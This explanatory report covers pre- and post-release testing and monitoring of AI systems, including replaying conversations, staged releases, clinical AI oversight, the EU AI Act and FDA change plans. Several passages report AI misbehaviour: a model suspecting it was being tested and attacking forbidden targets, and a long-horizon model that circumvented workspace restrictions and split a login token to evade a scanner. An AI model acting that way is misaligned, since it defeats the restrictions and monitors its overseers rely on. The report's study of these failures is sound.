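Outside testers had more trouble interpreting their results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced suspicions that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden targets in simulated security exercises, but could not tell how much of this behaviour was due to Astra believing the targets were fake.

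### What old conversations leave out

The main study covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It excluded conversations with attached files, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, ChatGPT Enterprise, and the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build their own products. These exclusions cover many specialised uses, so the forecasts may not apply if a hospital builds a tool on GPT-5.4 or a pharmacist uploads a prescription.

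Even when the data include a specialised use, an overall average can hide its risks. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is about a child's dose of medicine and that the new model answers 5% of these dangerously. A sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about 20 of them and, on average, one dangerous answer. The grader might not count that answer, because an honest mistake about a dose doesn't clearly belong to any of the 20 categories.

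Tests need very large samples to detect rare harms. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. In the example, the developer could pick conversations about children's doses 100 times as often and count each one as a hundredth of a conversation. A sample of the same size would then contain nearly 2,000 of these conversations and about 100 dangerous answers. Ensign and colleagues proposed the same kind of weighting for police records. But the method works only if the developer already knows that children's doses are worth checking, which it often does not.

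Sampling old conversations cannot reveal uses that began after they took place. If the new model can read X-rays and the old one could not, few of the old conversations will include an X-ray. People also change how they write to a model as they learn what it can do. In the notation of performative prediction, the simulation samples from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})$ when it should sample from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{new}})$. The difference was fairly small for these releases, but the team warns against assuming that it would stay small after a big jump in what a model can do.

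The new model also writes only the last reply in each replay, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model tends to make small concessions that build up over a long conversation, the replay won't show this. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were averages over all conversations, and most conversations may be too short to show the problem.

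### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's data, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

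Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that even old conversations from WildChat led GPT-5.1 to use its browser as a calculator about as often as in real use. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

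An outsider could therefore use public data for a rough check of an ordinary chatbot, but not of an agent. A deployer may have better data. For example, a hospital with records of its staff's questions could run them through a new version of the system before switching to it, if its privacy rules allow this. Those records would include the specialised uses that OpenAI's study left out. The hospital would still need someone to decide what counts as a bad answer.

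### Testing in the real setting

Deployment simulation resembles an older practice, silent running, in which a system processes live cases while staff work without seeing its output. Wong and colleagues ran the first version of Epic's sepsis model this way when they tested the revised one. Silent running uses the site's own patients, equipment and missing data. Testers can also check whether an alert would have come before or after the doctors acted, since the timing of alerts was the sepsis model's main weakness.

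Nobody acts on a silent system's output, so the system doesn't change the outcomes later used to judge it. But this also means that silent running cannot show whether staff would follow the alerts, ignore them or be overwhelmed by them. Silent running suits chatbots less well, because each message from a user depends on the reply before it. A silent chatbot can write only one reply before the real conversation goes another way. OpenAI's replays have the same limit.

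A trial in the setting where a system is used, such as the Swedish trial of AI in mammography, measures how people use it and what happens to them. This is the most important thing to know, but trials are often too slow for a model that its developer replaces every few months.

Domain experts can give an answer much sooner. OpenAI has specialists try its models on real tasks from their own fields and report what they find. A paediatric pharmacist would think to ask about a two-year-old's dose and would recognise a dangerous answer, whereas a random sample may not include the question and a general grader may miss the error. But experts see too few conversations to estimate how often a problem occurs. Developers may also give more weight to favourable numbers than to experts' doubts, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

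In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a small group first, then to more people if nothing goes wrong. Of these methods, only this one lets people find new uses before everyone has the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff with limited, monitored access saw failures that the existing tests had missed.

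Earlier models gave up when their workspace restrictions blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one task, its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack. The public benchmark it was working on had directions to post results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its restrictions and posted them there. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces to get past the scanner. A ten-minute test would probably have missed both problems.

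OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. When OpenAI replayed some of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It gave no rates, so it is hard to say how much safer the model became. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that learning from use works if the developer finds the underlying cause, but is dangerous if the developer only patches each problem as it appears. Training the model to remember its instructions comes closer to fixing the underlying cause than blocking one route to GitHub would have.

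The first group of users also has to be large enough and similar enough to later users. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). If a problem affects one user in 1,000, a random group of 200 has an 18% chance of including anyone affected. Early partners are unlikely to be a random group, and they probably include few people who would ask a chatbot about sleeping tablets late at night.

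Each stage of a release must also last long enough for problems to appear. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A few days may be enough to notice broken code or a strange tone, but not a change in the model's behaviour that develops as it stores memories over months, or a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

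## Who watches a system after release, and what do the rules require?

Some problems appear only after a staged release has ended, so someone has to keep measuring a system once everyone has it. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of this kind, from counting a hospital's alerts to interviewing the nurses who receive them. Lawmakers increasingly require it, but the available evidence suggests many organisations do little of it.

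### What makes monitoring hard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with excerpts from 87 papers and distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, each with its own obstacles.

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | One obstacle |
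|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers arrive late or never |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Researchers have studied these loops too little |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
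| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws and standards | Rules vary by place and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Useful measures depend on how a system is used. A hospital needs to know whether a sepsis alert came before the doctors acted, and a rail operator needs to know whether its recruiters still read to the end of the list. One participant said this variety had prevented their organisation from building simple monitoring tools into its platform. Deployers therefore have to design part of the monitoring themselves, and many have nobody trained to do it.

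The necessary information is also split between organisations. Finding out whether an update caused missed cases requires the developer's record of when the model changed and the hospital's record of which patients became ill. Sometimes the deployer lacks its part of the information because staff use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer cannot see.

Privacy obligations make it harder for developers to share evidence of problems that appear after release. Conversation logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and developers often promise business customers that they will keep this data private. A developer can publish summaries instead, but a summary broad enough to protect individuals may hide a local problem, such as a chatbot that keeps getting children's doses wrong at one pharmacy.

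Participants also asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how to measure drift when a developer keeps intervening in response to it. Users change too, as they learn what to ask and how far to trust the answers, so if a monitor records only the outputs, a change in the users may look like a change in the model. One participant called this loop between people and AI something "we're not thinking about enough". Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have studied them too little. Surveys offer limited help, because most people ignore pop-up questions and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

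Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what invited experts and others chose to mention, so their report is a good list of obstacles but doesn't measure how often each one makes monitoring fail. It also contains more questions than answers, including "who can act on it?" when monitoring finds a fault.

### What hospitals and AI companies do

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviews 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Researchers who write about a launch may leave out what happened later, so the review cannot establish Yesil's conclusion that such monitoring was entirely absent. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none that reported continued oversight would be compatible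 with up to about 22% of all such studies reporting it.

Two other papers support this, but their evidence is also limited. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. At launch, the items on data protection and purchasing were more complete than those on local testing, monitoring and the conditions for stopping the system. The researchers did not check whether a second assessor would have given the same scores. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no figure.

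Cost is one likely reason. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic, one of the best-resourced hospital systems in the United States, found the upkeep of clinical AI far more expensive than expected. As a rough example, suppose experts check 400 random cases a month for one system, at ten minutes each. If the true error rate is 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, small enough to notice a rise to 15%. The checks take about 67 hours a month, so a hospital with 12 such systems would need 800 hours a month, or about five full-time experts.

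Even fewer studies measure what happens to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search would miss hospitals' unpublished checks, so the real number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most of these devices to have any such evidence.

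AI companies are better placed to watch their products, since every conversation passes through their computers. OpenAI noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within a weekend. Several companies have made public commitments in a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

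The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company earned on each criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards alone do not explain the low scores. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is a serious gap for risks that change after release, because a company can only list risks that somebody has already thought of. Seven of the 12 policies also scored zero on the role of internal audit.

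These figures are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The frameworks also concern catastrophes, so a company could monitor everyday medical advice carefully and still score badly. However, vague promises matter more now that governments rely on them. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, it is hard to see how the company could break that promise.

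Perhaps nobody feels responsible for the gaps. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) examines cases including the sepsis alarm, the Thai eye clinics and the score based on cost of care, and argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly assigned. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association has proposed separate responsibilities for doctors, developers and health care organisations. As a professional association, it cannot impose duties on software companies, but legislators can.

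### What the European Union will require

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit and education, as well as AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not usually classed as high-risk, even if people ask it about sleeping tablets.

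Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

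Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly delayed the Act's requirements, which still demand too much of high-risk systems. Someone more worried about harm could instead object that the delay postpones requirements for systems that hospitals and employers already use.

Once the rules apply, the developer will have to monitor its system for as long as it is in use. Article 72 of the Act, the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires it to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance, and to check that the system still meets the legal requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system as its instructions describe and pass on relevant information. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed is dangerous, they must stop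 using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

Together, these duties could join the two halves of the evidence, but it is less clear how much a deployer has to hand over. Article 72 also excludes sensitive operational data from police forces, so the developer of a predictive policing product might never get the patrol records it needs to detect a runaway feedback loop.

Developers must write a monitoring plan. Under the 2024 text, they were due to get a binding template by February 2026. The amended Act replaces this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first group of high-risk systems has to comply.

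Article 15 covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The developer must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The policing example closely matches this situation, and one such measure there would be to give less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled areas.

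The clause fits other loops less well. The Act's preamble describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so the clause may not cover a bank whose staff retrain its model once a year, even though the bank lacks repayment records for the people it rejected. The hypothetical cancer model could harm patients without retraining. An agent that stores notes changes its behaviour while its weights stay fixed, and no court has decided whether that counts as learning. The Act's general duty to manage risks throughout a system's life may cover some of these cases, but it gives developers less specific direction.

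### When a change requires a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many systems, the developer does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

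| What happens | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the tool within limits that it documented at the first assessment | No, because it planned the change |
| The developer adds an unplanned feature that scores video interviews and makes the rankings less accurate | Yes, if the tool's compliance is affected |
| The developer adapts the tool to choose which staff to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose is new |
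| Different people start to apply, and the rankings get worse | No, because nobody has changed the tool |

The last case is drift from outside causes. It could do as much damage as a bad update, but only monitoring would reveal it.

Duties can also move from the developer to the deployer. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways this can happen: a deployer puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use. If the rail operator set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it would take on the developer's legal duties for that use, even though it could not retrain or inspect the model. Article 25 requires the original developer to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.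 A developer could put that statement in its terms of use, and the operator would then have no right to that help under Article 25.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when its rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. An older hiring tool could therefore remain exempt even as its performance drifts, but would become subject to the rules if its developer significantly redesigned it to correct the drift.

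The 2026 amendment strengthens enforcement by giving the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. A single authority can therefore examine both the model and the product around it. The office can demand access to a system, order a company to keep data and impose fines. Other authorities still supervise medical devices and several other groups of systems.

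### Approving an update in advance

The FDA has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. A company normally has to apply again before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes these plans as part of a wider shift at the FDA towards overseeing devices throughout their lives.

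In guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks developers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose the FDA has cleared an eye-screening model for one type of camera, but the model rejects too many dark pictures. In its plan, the developer proposes to retrain the model to accept darker pictures and to extend it to a second type of camera.

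The protocol states where the new pictures will come from, how specialists will establish the correct answers, and how the developer will keep the test pictures separate from the training data. It also sets a pass mark. For each camera, the developer must be reasonably confident that the new version catches at least 85% of the patients with disease. If it catches a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ such patients, an approximate lower limit for its true sensitivity is

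$$L = \hat{p} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The benefit in the risk assessment is that fewer patients have to travel for a second appointment. The main danger is that a dark patch could hide disease, so the protocol includes a separate test on dark pictures.

A year later the developer retrains the model. On the first camera, the new version catches 360 of 400 patients with disease, or 90%, and $L$ is 87%. It also passes the test on dark pictures, so the developer can release it and tell clinics what has changed. On the second camera it catches 54 of 60, also 90%, but $L$ is only 82%. If the model keeps catching 90%, the developer must test a total of about 140 patients with disease on that camera before releasing the new version for it. The developer can't lower the pass mark without going back to the FDA. Adding detection of glaucoma, a different eye disease, would require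 a new application because it would give the device a new purpose.

### What approval can miss or delay

A plan can only list changes that someone has foreseen, and many of the worst surprises after retraining were side effects. OpenAI, for example, did not intend to make its models talk about goblins. Similarly, a new version of a system that reads eye images might meet its sensitivity target in testing but miss a rare disease that the old version caught.

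Supporters of advance approval can reply that the plan authorises a retrained version only if it passes the protocol. In its guidance, the FDA also asks developers to consider the combined effect of all the planned changes, and that kind of check might have helped with GPT-4o. A good protocol would also compare the old and new versions patient by patient. This reply is fairly convincing for a device with one narrow task, but much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because no protocol could list everything that people might ask.

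Requiring fresh approval for every change would catch more unplanned effects, but patients would have to keep using the faulty version in the meantime. Suppose a fix would prevent $h$ missed diagnoses a day and a review takes $T$ days. Suppose also that the review has a probability $q$ of finding a fault in the fix that would otherwise have caused $H$ missed diagnoses. Waiting is worthwhile only if

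$$qH > hT$$

In an invented example, a fix would prevent 0.1 missed diagnoses a day, but reviewing it first takes 90 days, so waiting leads to nine missed diagnoses. If the review has a 5% chance of catching a hidden fault that would cause 100 missed diagnoses, it prevents five on average, and the developer should release the fix at once. If the fault could cause 400, the review prevents 20 on average, and the developer should wait for it.

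Advance approval is a compromise in which the regulator examines the method early and the developer tests each update when it is ready. A plan could also allow an immediate return to the last approved version, which would be especially useful for language models. Cursor's coding model, though not a medical device, has a five-hour training cycle that could produce 432 checkpoints during a 90-day review.

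Both approaches depend on measuring the right thing. Accuracy can rise while a model harms patients, as the cancer example showed, and an average can hide a local failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore recommends tracking patients' outcomes, false alarms and how often staff override the system, with separate results for each hospital, device and patient group.

Monitoring a system after release can be expensive, and figures for small groups are noisy, but some measures cost little. A hospital can count overrides and missing inputs automatically, then have its experts investigate where those counts change. It should interpret the counts with care, because a fall in overrides could mean that the system has improved or that tired staff have stopped checking it.

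The rules also do not settle how bad a result has to be before someone acts. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, leaves the question of which measures should trigger action to future research. Until there is better evidence, a hospital can at least choose its own limits before launch and name a person with authority to switch the system off. If it waits until the figures get worse, the staff who decide whether the decline is serious may be the same people who bought the system.
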